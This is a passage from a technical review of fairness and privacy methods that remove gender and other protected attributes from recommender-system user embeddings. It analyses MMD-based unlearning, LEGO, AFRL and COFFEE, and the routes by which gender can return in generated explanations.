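A company may want to remove a protected attribute from a recommender that is already running, when it no longer has the training data or can't afford to retrain the model. In *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assume that engineers have only the trained model and the users' attribute labels. Their method edits the user embeddings directly.

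They measure the difference between groups with maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which compares how similar users are within and across groups. Each pair of users gets a similarity between 0 and 1 that falls as the distance between them grows. The measure is

MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity across the groups

Suppose many users share each of the four points at (±1, ±1), with women at two opposite corners and men at the other two, and similarity is e^(−distance²/2). Two random users of the same gender are at the same point half the time and at opposite points otherwise, so their average similarity is 0.51. A man and a woman always have a similarity of 0.14. MMD² is therefore about 0.75. With this kind of similarity, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

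Comparing every pair of eight groups, such as countries, takes 28 comparisons. Chen and colleagues instead compare each group with a sample of all users, which takes eight. On LFM-2b, this halved the running time for removing country from one recommender, from 96 to 48 seconds. Adversarial training took 1,458 seconds.

The second part of their loss preserves each user's original top 20 items, in the same order if possible. An earlier version only kept the new embeddings close to the old ones, but a small change in an embedding can greatly change the recommended list. When the team added random noise to the embeddings 300 times, the new loss correlated with the similarity between the original and new lists at −0.77, compared with −0.26 for the distance between embeddings.

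Balanced accuracy for gender on MovieLens-1M fell from 0.760 to 0.504 in a neural recommender, while NDCG fell only from 0.0574 to 0.0568. Removal was less complete when gender and age were removed together. Chen and colleagues combine the two balanced accuracies into a weighted average, for which chance is 0.40. Joint removal lowered this average from 0.667 to 0.439. Calculated from the results of removing each attribute separately, it would be 0.401.

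If the old recommendation lists reveal gender, an embedding with no gender information can't reproduce them. So if those lists barely change, the embedding must still contain gender information, even if one attacker fails to detect it. Training an attacker to predict gender from the new lists would test this directly.

LEGO, a system by Yu and colleagues, also works on finished embeddings but measures leakage differently. It trains a small neural network to predict the attribute, then compares the log-probability the network gives to the user's true label with the average it gives to labels taken from random users. If the embedding contains no information about the attribute, the two should be equal. LEGO alternates between training this network and adjusting the embeddings to reduce the difference.

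This method is closer to adversarial training than its description suggests, because the embeddings are still trained against a classifier that is learning at the same time. The main difference is that an adversary's gradient almost vanishes when the attribute is obvious, while LEGO's would stay the same size in the earlier worked example with two equal groups. LEGO can still move users' embeddings too far, because the estimate can fall below zero and keep falling. To prevent this, it limits how far the whole table of embeddings may move from the original.

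To protect several attributes, LEGO makes one copy of the embeddings per attribute, removes that attribute from the copy, and then takes a weighted average of the copies. The averaging can bring attributes back. Suppose the first number in an embedding reveals gender, the second reveals age, and a user's embedding is (1, 1). Removing gender gives (0, 1), and removing age gives (1, 0). Their average is (0.5, 0.5). Both attributes are as easy to read as before, because this process halves every user's numbers.

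The results are consistent with this problem. In the graph-based recommender LightGCN on MovieLens-1M, LEGO removed 94% of the attacker's advantage over chance when it protected gender alone. It removed 65% of the average advantage when it protected gender and age together, and 49% when it protected gender, age and occupation. NDCG hardly changed in any case.

Yu and colleagues offer a theorem as a guarantee that LEGO protects several attributes at once. It compares the information left by LEGO with the information left by an ideal version that cleans and combines the embeddings in a single step. For k attributes, the two can differ by at most

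2kL(C + 2ε)

where L says how fast the information can change as the embeddings move, C limits the size of the original embeddings, and ε limits how far they may move. The bound says nothing about how much information the ideal version leaves. In LightGCN, the estimated total for the three attributes was 0.786 with LEGO and 0.754 with the single-step version, so the two are close but neither is near zero.

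### Letting users choose

Like the adversarial filters described earlier, some newer systems let each user decide what to hide. In *Modular Debiasing of Latent User Representations in Prototype-based Recommender Systems*, Melchiorre, Masoudian and colleagues use a recommender that describes each user by their similarity to a few dozen prototypes, each representing a pattern of taste. They leave the trained recommender unchanged and learn a set of multipliers for each user, which the system can switch on or off. A multiplier below 1 weakens a pattern, and one above 1 strengthens it.

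On MovieLens-1M, the learned multipliers tended to weaken romance, drama and comedy and strengthen action and science fiction for women, and to do the reverse for men. In the one list that the researchers show, a woman's recommendations lost some romances and gained science fiction. This difference means the multipliers would probably reveal gender themselves, so a company would have to protect both the multipliers and the original embeddings.

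This system has separate multipliers for each attribute but doesn't yet combine them. *Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment* (Zhu, Zhang and Yang, 2024) handles combinations with a single model, AFRL. It splits each embedding into one part for each attribute and one part for tastes unrelated to any of them. If a user wants to hide gender, AFRL blanks out the gender part and a small network combines the rest.

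AFRL still uses adversaries to remove attribute information from the part of the embedding that represents general taste. It also keeps all the information about attributes the user hasn't hidden, even where that information overlaps with a hidden attribute. If occupation is correlated with gender, an embedding that hides gender but keeps occupation still contains some information about gender.

In a recommender that predicts the next item in a sequence, AFRL reduced the AUC for gender from 0.755 to 0.554 and NDCG from 0.571 to 0.557. PFRec, an adversarial method, reduced the AUC further, to 0.518, but its NDCG was only 0.478.

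### How the methods compare

The table gives each system's results for removing gender alone on MovieLens-1M. The three middle rows all use LightGCN.

| System | When it is applied | What theory guarantees, and against which attackers | Attributes handled | Gender leakage | Recommendation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | During fine-tuning | Nothing in its final form; a full linear projection would defeat the linear probes behind it | Three together | AUC 0.719 → within 0.009 of 0.5 | Right film first: 58.0% → 39.7% |
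| Feng and colleagues (RAID) | During training | Chance for any attacker, if the groups match exactly | One, or more with extra loss terms | Balanced accuracy 0.702 → 0.500 | NDCG 0.050 → 0.044 |
| Chen and colleagues | After training, without the training data | Chance for any attacker, if the groups match exactly | One or two | Balanced accuracy 0.718 → 0.507 | NDCG 0.056 → 0.056 |
| Yu and colleagues (LEGO) | After training, without the training data | A limit on the harm from combining copies, but none on leakage | Up to three | Balanced accuracy 0.713 → 0.512 | NDCG 0.046 → 0.045 |
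| Melchiorre and colleagues, using MMD | After training, with the training data | Chance for any attacker, if the groups match exactly | One at a time | Balanced accuracy 0.789 → 0.542 | NDCG 0.063 → 0.062 |
| Zhu and colleagues (AFRL) | After training, with the training data | Keeps the attributes a user hasn't hidden, if every part trains perfectly; no limit on leakage | Any combination of three | AUC 0.755 → 0.554 | NDCG 0.571 → 0.557 |

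The condition "if the groups match exactly" matters because training only makes the groups similar, and only for the users it has seen. The quality figures come from different tests. Cui and Zhu and their colleagues rank the right film among 100 candidates, which is much easier than ranking it in the whole catalogue.

The studies also use different attackers, and some may be weak. Chen and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both use neural networks with a strong penalty on large weights. In the software Yu and colleagues used, the penalty is 10,000 times the default. An attacker needs large weights to detect a small difference between groups, so an attacker with this penalty may miss information that remains in a cleaned embedding.

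In the middle rows, all three studies use LightGCN with the same dataset and attribute, and in each the new method beats adversarial training on both leakage and accuracy. The comparison may not be fair, though, because the results for adversarial training vary widely between the studies. The studies also share two authors, Chaochao Chen and Yuyuan Li.

| Study | Balanced accuracy with adversarial training | Change in NDCG |
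|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.718 → 0.552 | −5% |
| Feng and colleagues | 0.702 → 0.598 | −14% |
| Yu and colleagues | 0.713 → 0.642 | −52% |

Chen and colleagues' method lowered LightGCN's NDCG by 0.5% in their own study, but it lowered NDCG by 35% when Yu and colleagues compared it with LEGO.

Melchiorre and colleagues provide a better test. They trained the same multipliers on the same recommender, once with MMD and once with an adversary, and they invented neither technique. The adversarial version averaged the losses of several adversaries because a single one had been unstable. These are the results at the strongest settings they report. "Music" is the subset of LFM-2b with demographic labels.

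| Data and attribute | Chance | Balanced accuracy: no removal | MMD | Adversary | NDCG: no removal | MMD | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, gender | 0.50 | 0.789 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.0625 | 0.0618 | 0.0620 |
| Films, age | 0.14 | 0.465 | 0.232 | 0.232 | 0.0625 | 0.0594 | 0.0618 |
| Music, gender | 0.50 | 0.723 | 0.536 | 0.600 | 0.0754 | 0.0745 | 0.0755 |
| Music, age | 0.25 | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.390 | 0.0754 | 0.0626 | 0.0755 |

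For gender on films, the methods are practically tied. For gender on music, MMD is better. A weaker setting of it gave a balanced accuracy of 0.567 and an NDCG of 0.0755, so it hid gender better than the adversary with no extra loss of recommendation accuracy. For age, the adversary is better. On films, it hid age as well as MMD did, with a smaller loss of recommendation accuracy. On music, a weaker setting of MMD gave a balanced accuracy of 0.406 and an NDCG of 0.0697, both worse than the adversary's.

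MMD may have done badly on age because of how the researchers applied it. Their version compares only two groups, so they compared the largest age group with everyone else. In the music data, this put listeners aged 19 to 32 in one group and combined teenagers with people over 32 in the other. The loss therefore didn't directly penalize embeddings that separated teenagers from people over 40. Comparing every age group with a sample of all users, as Chen and colleagues do, would avoid this problem.

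## By what routes can a removed attribute return in generated text?

Tests of removal methods usually measure what an attacker can predict from a user embedding. A generator that writes text for the user often has other inputs too. These include the item to write about, and the prompt may also contain the user's name, past purchases, reviews or latest message. Any of these inputs may reveal the user's gender even if the embedding no longer does.

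### The limit on what a text can reveal

Let A be the protected attribute, Z the user embedding, X the item, P the prompt and T the generated text. The mutual information I(A; T) is the number of bits of information that the text supplies about the attribute. It is zero when the two are independent. If the generator has no information about the user except Z, X and P, then

I(A; T) ≤ I(A; Z, X, P)

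The data processing inequality implies that the text can reveal no more about the attribute than its three inputs do together. If a reader can guess gender correctly from 70% of the texts, someone with the inputs could run the generator, read the result and make the same guess, so the inputs must allow at least 70% accuracy too. Generators usually pick words partly at random, but this adds no information about gender.

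The right-hand side splits into three parts, where the vertical bar means "given":

I(A; Z, X, P) = I(A; Z) + I(A; X | Z) + I(A; P | Z, X)

Perfect removal makes the first term zero. The second term is the information about the attribute that the item adds once the embedding is known, and the third is what the prompt adds once both are known.

Inputs can also reveal gender in combination when none does so alone. Suppose a cleaned embedding records only whether a user prefers long or short films, and half of each gender prefers each. The recommender gives a drama to women who prefer long films and men who prefer short ones, and a war film to everyone else. Neither the embedding nor the film alone reveals a user's gender, but the sentence "You like long films, so try this drama" can only be for a woman. A weaker version can happen whenever the recommended item depends on information that engineers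 have removed from the embedding.

The inequality sets a maximum, and the text may reveal much less. For example, a generator that writes the same sentence for everyone reveals nothing about the attribute, whatever its inputs contain.

Gender can get into the text by four routes. The embedding may still contain information that the attacker missed, the choice of item may depend on gender, and the prompt may contain clues to it. The generator can also add gendered wording without any information about the user.

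### Information the attacker missed

A generator may find patterns that the attacker missed. In the earlier example of four users at (±1, ±1), a linear attacker learns nothing. But a generator is a nonlinear network, so it could learn to write "she" when the product of the two numbers is positive and "he" when it is negative. The text would then reveal the user's gender. Linear erasure therefore doesn't guarantee text free of gender information.

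The text in this example seems to contain more information than the embedding. The data processing inequality rules this out for mutual information, which assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes a measure that counts only the information a limited set of predictors can use. For example, an encrypted message may contain an opponent's complete plans but is useless until someone decrypts it. By this measure, computation can "create usable information", so the inequality can fail. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses the same measure but says there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The two accounts are compatible because the inequality still holds for mutual information.

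An attacker could predict gender from text written from the same embeddings with a balanced accuracy above the 0.572 achieved against Adv-MultVAE on films. A more direct test would generate text for users whose gender is known and train a new attacker on that text.

### The item

Suppose a system recommends a romance to 60% of women and 30% of men, and a generator then explains each recommendation:

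| | Gets the romance | Gets something else |
|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 60 | 40 |
| 100 men | 30 | 70 |

A reader who guesses "woman" when the text names the romance and "man" otherwise correctly identifies 60 women and 70 men, or 130 of 200 people (65%). This holds no matter how thoroughly gender has been removed from the embedding. The guess relies only on the film's title, so it works even if the explanation contains no gendered words.

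One such text supplies only about 0.07 bits of information, but several together supply more. Suppose a reader sees ten explanations for the same user, and each independently has the same 60% or 30% chance of being for a romance. Guessing "woman" when at least five are for romances, and "man" otherwise, is right about 84% of the time.

Two common arrangements leave this route open. In one, a ranker uses the original embedding to choose the item, and the generator uses the cleaned embedding to explain it. In the other, the item comes from the user's history, which lets researchers compare the generated explanation with the user's actual review. Explanation generators such as COFFEE, which the next section covers, take the user and the item as separate inputs, so cleaning the user input does not change the item input.

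The attribute can't return by this route if the system chooses the item from the clean embedding alone. Women and men have the same distribution of clean embeddings, so any rule that uses only the embedding recommends the romance to equal shares of both. If that share is 45%, the reader guesses correctly for 45 of the 100 women and 55 of the 100 men, which is no better than chance. In the formula, both I(A; Z) and I(A; X | Z) are zero.

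If removal is incomplete, the attribute can still return by this route, but to a lesser extent. The difference between the shares of women and men who get the romance can't exceed the total variation distance between their embeddings. The distance calculated earlier for Adv-MultVAE was 0.144, assuming that no stronger attacker exists. At that distance, the difference would be at most 14.4 percentage points, compared with 30 in the example, and a reader could use whether the text names the romance to guess a user's gender correctly at most 57.2% of the time.

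Using the embedding alone also rules out some common features of recommenders. For example, leaving out films the user has already seen makes the choice also depend on the original history. An explanation that begins "Because you watched" takes a title directly from that history.

### Names, purchases and phrasing in the prompt

A name in the prompt can change what a language model recommends. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models*, gave several versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a user's browsing history and asked them to rank news stories or jobs. They kept the history the same and varied the user's name, using about 2,100 popular first names. The models recommended more political news for men's names, and more news about life, health, art and sport for women's names. They also recommended more service work for men's names and more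 medical work for women's names.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much ranking quality differed between groups. For gender and race, the differences were two to four times larger with names than with explicit labels such as "male" or "white". They measured ranked lists, so the study doesn't show how names affect wording. An explanation of the top item would still reflect the difference, because the text would describe whichever item ranked first.

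Purchases can suggest gender too. In *The LLM Wears Prada* (2025), GPT-4o predicted gender from online shopping data. The study measured each product type's association with the predicted gender as a log odds ratio, where zero means no association. Power tools scored −2.02, towards "male", and nail polish scored 1.96, towards "female". When the prompt told the model to avoid stereotypes, different products had the strongest associations, but the scores were about as large, at −2.12 for fitness benches and 2.13 for baby walkers. These figures describe the model's guesses, which may be wrong, so a woman who buys power tools might get text written for a man.

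A user's phrasing can affect a reply even when the prompt contains no name or stated gender. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two ways. One version used features that linguists associate with women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "lovely" and "we" instead of "I". The other used more direct phrasing associated with men's writing.

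They then compared the replies from four language models. Phrasing associated with women generally led to plainer, easier-to-read replies for emails and job applications, though not on every measure or in every model. Effects on length were inconsistent, and effects on resignation letters were weak, perhaps because there were only 27 of them. GPT-4's replies were also less formal for all three kinds of document.

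Imitation of the user's style seems to explain only part of how the models' replies differ. Van Koevering and Field tested this by checking how well each property of the request predicted the same property of the reply. The complexity of the request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the reply, and usually much less. Politeness hardly differed between replies, although requests in the women-associated style had at least seven times as much polite wording.

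Adding "Sign off as" and a typical man's or woman's name had no significant effect on the replies. The hidden states of a small Llama model still contained information about the name's gender, which linear probes recovered with 71.7% accuracy. The probes recovered the style of phrasing with 98.8% accuracy.

This is consistent with names affecting rankings. A sign-off name is an instruction for ending a document, while the name in a ranking prompt describes the person who will receive the recommendations. The studies also used different models, all of them old by late 2026.

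The phrasing experiment shows that a gender-associated style can change a reply, but it doesn't measure how well the reply reveals gender. The style itself doesn't reliably indicate gender, since many men write "maybe" and many women don't. The rewritten requests also combined several of these features. In WildChat, the collection of real conversations that supplied the requests, hedges such as "maybe" appear in only 5.1% of full-sentence prompts, and tag questions such as "isn't it?" in 0.66%. The replies that men and women actually receive therefore probably differ less than the replies to the two rewritten versions.

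### Cleaning the prompt

If the prompt states the user's identity, a system can remove the statement before generating an answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, tested such a system, known as identity-masked generation, in January 2026:

1. A language tool finds phrases that state an identity, such as "I am a woman".
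2. A language model judges whether removing each phrase would change the information needed for a correct answer.
3. Another model rewrites the question without the irrelevant phrases, and the system answers the rewritten question.

An optional final step adapts the style of the answer to the user and checks that the meaning hasn't changed.

The experiments used three language models and 18 identities, covering gender, age, race, religion, education and employment. On each benchmark, the disparity is how far the score for each identity was from the average over all identities. The table shows how much that disparity changed, averaged over the models. For comparison, it includes a simpler method that only tells the model not to use the user's identity.

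| Benchmark | What it tests | Change with masking | Change with an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | −77% | −11% |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | −89% | −73% |
| AmbigQA | Answering ambiguous questions | −73% | −10% |
| StrongReject | Refusing harmful requests | −57% | +32% |

The 89% reduction comes mostly from gpt-oss-20B, whose disparity fell from 4.48 to 0.25 percentage points. Disparities in the other two models fell by 53% and 63% on the same benchmark. Masking did not reduce answer quality. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.3 scored 0.805 with masking and 0.803 on questions that had never mentioned an identity.

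The rewriting matched human judgement in 98.8% of 500 cases. In one error, the system removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

These benchmarks measure correct answers and refusals, so they don't show whether the wording became less gendered. The system detects only stated identities, so a request full of "maybe" and "isn't it?" would pass through unchanged. Zhang and colleagues leave writing style to future work.

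Removing style from the prompt as well can destroy the personalisation. Arefin and Hammad (2026), in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, tested this in September 2026 with the tweet histories of 250 users. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to paraphrase a tweet to suit each user's profile, first using the original history and then an anonymised version. Claude had rewritten the anonymised version to remove demographic clues, cultural references, personal details, specialist references and slang. They used another model to check the rewritten histories, some of which were then rewritten again.

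Two other language models then judged whether Claude's paraphrase or a human-written version of the same tweet was more personalised. They chose Claude's version 49.7% of the time with the original histories, but only 13.0% with the anonymised ones. They also judged that 94.8% of the anonymised histories kept their original meaning, so the loss was mainly stylistic.

A small survey gave a similar result. With the original history, five of 15 people chose the model's reply as sounding more like the user, seven chose the human reply, and three chose both. With the anonymised history, nobody chose the model's reply alone.

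The language-model judges compared each pair with the user's original history, so a paraphrase without the user's slang was always likely to lose. The experiment mainly measures how large that loss is.

Anonymisation also removed style more effectively than demographic information. The share of histories with slang or informal language fell from 98.8% to zero, but the share with clues to age, gender or other demographic details fell only from 18.8% to 11.6%. The share with personal details fell from 81.6% to 48.4%. Arefin and Hammad did not train an attacker to predict gender from the paraphrases, so the study doesn't show how much protection users gained in return for the lost personalisation.

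### The generator's own stereotypes

Generated text can also contain gendered wording when none of the inputs reveals the user's gender. Suppose a system chooses films from a clean embedding and recommends a romance to 45% of women and 45% of men. If the generator always describes the film as "perfect for a girls' night in", the phrase reveals nothing about the recipient, but half the people who read it are men.

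A test with counterfactual pairs would miss this problem, because the text is the same whichever gender the prompt states. An attacker trained on the texts would also guess gender no better than chance. Researchers can find the problem only by examining what the text says and whether the wording suits its readers.

If 60% of women and 30% of men get the romance instead, a reader who assumes that everyone who gets the same phrase is a woman, and everyone else a man, is right only 65% of the time. The phrase makes the recipient's gender look obvious, but it gives no more information about gender than the title does.

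Stereotyped wording can come from the training data. In *Examining the Presence of Gender Bias in Customer Reviews Using Word Embedding*, Mishra, Mishra and Rathee (2019) found that word vectors learned from customer reviews reflect gender stereotypes. The method is old, but reviews are still a natural source of text for training models to generate explanations.

A text can still suggest a person's gender after pronouns and words such as "girls" are removed. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) collected 316 descriptions of people's appearance that contain no explicit gender label. They asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to say each one about a woman, a man or a non-binary person. Participants associated 53% of the descriptions significantly more with one gender than with the others. Ratings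 from 16 language models partly matched theirs. The study covers physical appearance, so the share may differ for descriptions of films or products.

### When the vector is the only input

Some experiments turn a vector back into text without a separate item or prompt, so any information about the original gender must come from the vector. These vectors represent short biographies rather than recommender users, but the experiments directly test whether editing a vector changes the gender in the text.

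*Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) converted biographies into vectors, edited the vectors and used another model to reconstruct text from them. The reconstructed texts are called string counterfactuals. One edit swaps gender by giving the vectors of one group the same average and spread as those of the other. Another is LEACE, the linear erasure method described earlier, which gives both groups the same average. Annotators then judged whether the person in each text was male, female or unclear. Each row of the table covers 100 biographies.

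| Edit | Original gender | Before: male / female / unclear | After: male / female / unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Female | 3 / 97 / 0 | 82 / 17 / 1 |
| Swap | Male | 90 / 10 / 0 | 9 / 86 / 5 |
| LEACE | Female | 11 / 85 / 4 | 66 / 26 / 8 |
| LEACE | Male | 92 / 5 / 3 | 64 / 32 / 4 |

After the swap, 82% of female biographies read as male and 86% of male biographies as female. Some changes went beyond pronouns and names. When male doctors became female, for example, the reconstructed text often replaced "Dr." with "Ms".

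After LEACE erased gender, annotators read biographies of women and men as male about equally often. The best guess of the original gender from the annotators' labels would have been right about 90% of the time before the edit and 53% afterwards, which is indistinguishable from chance with this many texts. Annotators still assigned a gender to more than 90% of the texts, so the edit had not made them gender-neutral.

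However, giving a text a single gender label can hide clues that remain in it. One reconstructed biography of a woman starts with "He" but later calls her Diana. Another, of a man, starts with "She" but later mentions "Mr. Robinson". An attacker trained on the reconstructed texts might have used such clues, but Avitan and colleagues didn't train one.

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, September 2026) presents a method that changes gendered words more often than earlier edits do, but also changes more of the remaining text. The method reshapes each group's vectors step by step until both groups have nearly the same bell-shaped distribution. Each group's transformation is reversible, so to turn a woman's biography into a man's, the method applies the women's transformation and then reverses the men's. It swaps the two transformations for a man's biography.

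The text experiment used 628 short biographies. It measured the share of gendered words, such as "he", "her" and "Mr", that matched the intended gender. It also measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences the result shares with a version made by swapping the gendered words using simple rules.

| Edit to the vector | Gender words matching the target | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
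| Shift by the difference between the group averages | 46% | 61.0 |
| Match the other group's average and spread | 65% | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 |
| Linear approximation of MUtE | 92% | 31.2 |
| None; vector of the rule-swapped text | 98% | 78.7 |

The second row is essentially the swap that Avitan and colleagues used. Its 65% isn't comparable with their 82% and 86%, because one study counted words and the other asked people about whole biographies. One of the reconstructed texts includes "He received her BA", which has one masculine and one feminine pronoun.

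Saillenfest attributes the higher BLEU scores of the older edits partly to the fact that they leave the text almost unchanged. But the last row shows that a text can change gender and still keep most of its wording, so MUtE changes more than it needs to. In one example, it correctly changed "he" to "she" but also changed the location of the person's college from Pennsylvania to South Carolina.

MUtE can also erase gender instead of swapping it. After erasure on four sets of text vectors, newly trained neural-network attackers were generally about as accurate as a constant guess. Saillenfest reconstructed text only from the swapped vectors, so it's unknown whether text from the erased ones would be neutral or still contain gendered words, as it did after LEACE.

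## Do explanations written from a cleaned embedding treat users alike?

Removing gender from user embeddings can make generated explanations more equal, but in the most direct experiment it closed only about half of the gap between men and women. In *COFFEE* (2022, revised 2023), Wang, Wang and colleagues studied a generator that wrote more detailed explanations for men than for women. They compared adversarial removal of gender with their own method, which keeps gender in the model and trains it to write equally detailed explanations for both.

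### How PETER turns a vector into a sentence

COFFEE starts from PETER, a generator that Li, Zhang and Chen built in *Personalized Transformer for Explainable Recommendation* (2021). PETER is a two-layer Transformer, a tiny version of the network behind today's language models. Its input begins with the user's vector and the item's vector, followed by the explanation so far. From these, the network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, adds one word and repeats. It learns from sentences in users' own reviews.

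A plain Transformer trained this way tends to make little use of the user and item vectors. A given user and item appear together only once, while common words appear constantly, so the network learns to write much the same sentence for everyone. PETER is therefore also trained to predict all the words of the explanation at once, in any order, from the position of the item's vector, which receives information from the user's vector too.

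This ties each user's vector to the words that person tends to use, and presumably to how much detail they go into, so a gender difference in the reviews can become a gender difference in the explanations.

### The gap in detail

Wang and colleagues measured detail by feature coverage, the number of distinct item features an explanation mentions. A sentence that praises a game controller's triggers and price has a coverage of two. Men's Amazon reviews of video games and films had higher coverage on average, and PETER reproduced the difference.

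In one example, PETER generated explanations of the same Wii controller for two users, Chadwick, who had written a long review, and Noemi, who had written a short one. Chadwick's explanation had three sentences about the controller and the console, while Noemi's was only "the controller worked very well".

More features don't always make a better explanation, so the researchers asked people to rate explanations of film recommendations. Both male and female raters found explanations with higher coverage more informative, detailed and helpful. Of the automatic measures the researchers tried, including length and grammar, only coverage was consistently related to these ratings.

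### A gender token and a reward for equal detail

COFFEE splits the user's representation into a vector for the user's own preferences and a gender vector, called the attribute token, that all users of the same gender share. An adversary tries to predict gender from the preference vector, which pushes gender information out of that vector and into the token. The researchers can then create a counterfactual pair by switching the token and leaving the user and item unchanged.

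After this first stage of training, they freeze the vectors and adjust only the generator. They add a penalty to its loss:

λ · |average coverage with the user's own token − average coverage with the other token|

The number of features in a finished text has no gradient, so training has to use rewards. For each user and item, the generator writes several explanations with each token. Training then raises the probability of explanations that would narrow the difference and lowers the probability of those that would widen it. The setting η controls whether training focuses on improving the worse explanations or cutting back the better ones.

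Suppose a man's explanations have 8, 7 and 6 features with his own token, and 4, 5 and 6 with the other. With η at 0.6, the value used for games and films, the rewards are:

| Token | Features in the explanation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 8 | −0.13 |
| Man | 7 | 0 |
| Man | 6 | +0.13 |
| Woman | 4 | −0.20 |
| Woman | 5 | 0 |
| Woman | 6 | +0.20 |

Training favours the shorter list of features when the model is given the man's token and the longer list when it is given the woman's, with 1.5 times as much weight on the second preference. A variant, COFFEE-NT, rewards equality in the number of features plus the number of words, because longer texts usually mention more features.

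### Results on video games

The games data cover 9,511 users and 59,374 reviews. The adversarial baseline adds an adversary to PETER's user vectors, following the approach of Li, Chen and colleagues (2021). The back-translation baseline translates the training reviews into Chinese and back to remove personal style.

ROUGE-1 measures how many words an explanation shares with the user's actual review. BERTScore compares the two texts by meaning, using vectors from a language model. The gap is the difference between average coverage for men and for women. All figures are averages of three runs.

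| System | Gender gap | Average coverage | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETER | 1.18 | 6.53 | 19.95 | 14.14 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.62 | 6.12 | 16.13 | 12.84 |
| Back-translation | 0.65 | 5.42 | 13.42 | 9.55 |
| Gender token, no reward | 1.40 | 5.78 | 17.73 | 14.08 |
| Gender token, then switched off | 0.63 | 5.26 | 16.55 | 12.72 |
| COFFEE | 0.68 | 6.34 | 16.73 | 14.12 |
| COFFEE-NT | 0.08 | 6.27 | 17.38 | 14.02 |

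Adversarial removal reduced the gap by 47%. Plain COFFEE reduced it slightly less, and only COFFEE-NT nearly eliminated it. COFFEE's advantage over adversarial removal in text quality depends on the metric. Its BERTScore hardly changed, while adversarial removal lowered BERTScore by 9%. But COFFEE lowered ROUGE-1 by 16%, not much less than the 19% drop with adversarial removal.

Switching off the gender token worked about as well as adversarial removal, which makes sense because the two systems are nearly the same. In both, the generator writes from a user vector that an adversary has cleaned, without the user's gender as an input.

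The remaining gap of about 0.6 features must come from something other than the token. With the token but no reward, the gap was 1.40, and swapping the token changed a group's average coverage by 0.75. If both differences point the same way, giving men and women the same token would leave a gap of about 0.65, very close to what the researchers found when they turned the token off.

Some of that remainder may be gender information that the adversary failed to remove. Wang and colleagues didn't train an attacker on the cleaned vectors, so the amount left is unknown. Some may also come from the items, since each test explanation is for a game the user reviewed, and men and women may review different games.

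### Who gains when the gap narrows?

A gap can close because women's explanations improve or because men's get worse. The paper doesn't give separate averages for men and women, but the overall average and the gap limit what they can be. If the test data contained equal numbers of explanations for men and women, and men's were still the more detailed, the averages would be:

| System | Men | Women |
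|---|---|---|
| PETER | 7.12 | 5.94 |
| Adversarial removal | 6.43 | 5.81 |
| COFFEE | 6.68 | 6.00 |
| COFFEE-NT | 6.31 | 6.23 |

On this assumption, adversarial removal made explanations less detailed for both groups, and the gap narrowed only because men lost more detail. Women would have gained detail only if men accounted for more than 73% of the explanations. COFFEE-NT would have given women about 0.3 more features and men about 0.8 fewer.

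Explanations can have equal coverage and still reveal a user's gender. Suppose explanations written for women mention a game's story, music and characters, while those written for men mention its graphics, speed and weapons. Both have a coverage of three, but a reader could easily guess the user's gender. The experiment measured how much detail users receive and didn't test whether anyone could infer gender from the text.

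The number of features alone gives a weak clue to a user's gender, though the wording might reveal much more. If coverage within each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, someone who saw only the number of features could guess gender with a balanced accuracy of about 0.58 at PETER's original gap and 0.54 after adversarial removal.

### Films, restaurants and an older generator

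The film data have the same protected attribute. In the restaurant data, from the review site Yelp, the protected attribute is the restaurant's price range, so the experiment tests whether explanations treat restaurants alike rather than users. PETER mentioned 3.26 features for the cheapest restaurants and 4.03 for the most expensive. The gap for the three price groups is the average difference between pairs of groups.

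| Data | System | Gap | Average coverage | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | PETER | 0.57 | 5.61 | 18.04 | 19.93 |
| Films | Adversarial removal | 0.26 | 5.14 | 17.20 | 18.94 |
| Films | Token switched off | 0.27 | 4.71 | 17.35 | 19.34 |
| Films | COFFEE | 0.07 | 5.45 | 17.77 | 20.13 |
| Films | COFFEE-NT | 0.00 | 5.08 | 19.34 | 19.52 |
| Yelp | PETER | 0.51 | 3.78 | 18.71 | 19.82 |
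| Yelp | Adversarial removal | 0.28 | 3.18 | 17.25 | 18.34 |
| Yelp | Token switched off | 0.32 | 3.37 | 18.53 | 19.75 |
| Yelp | COFFEE | 0.13 | 3.68 | 17.97 | 20.58 |
| Yelp | COFFEE-NT | 0.03 | 3.61 | 17.41 | 20.21 |

Adversarial removal again roughly halved the gap, and text quality fell less than on games. On films, however, the average fell by 0.47 features while the gap narrowed by only 0.31. If men's explanations remained more detailed than women's, then women's must have become less detailed, whatever the balance of men and women in the data.

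The researchers turned off COFFEE's own adversary in the film version by setting its weight to zero. Even so, switching off the gender token left almost the same gap as adversarial removal. A separate token may therefore absorb much of the gender difference by itself, perhaps because it is the easiest place for the model to store what all men or all women share.

Adversarial removal halves the gap less reliably with a different generator. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with NRT, an older recurrent network that also writes from user and item vectors. Removal narrowed NRT's gap only from 1.42 to 1.25 on games, compared with 0.04 for COFFEE-NT, and from 0.46 to 0.24 on films. How much a cleaned vector equalises the text evidently depends on how the generator uses it.

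### What human readers noticed

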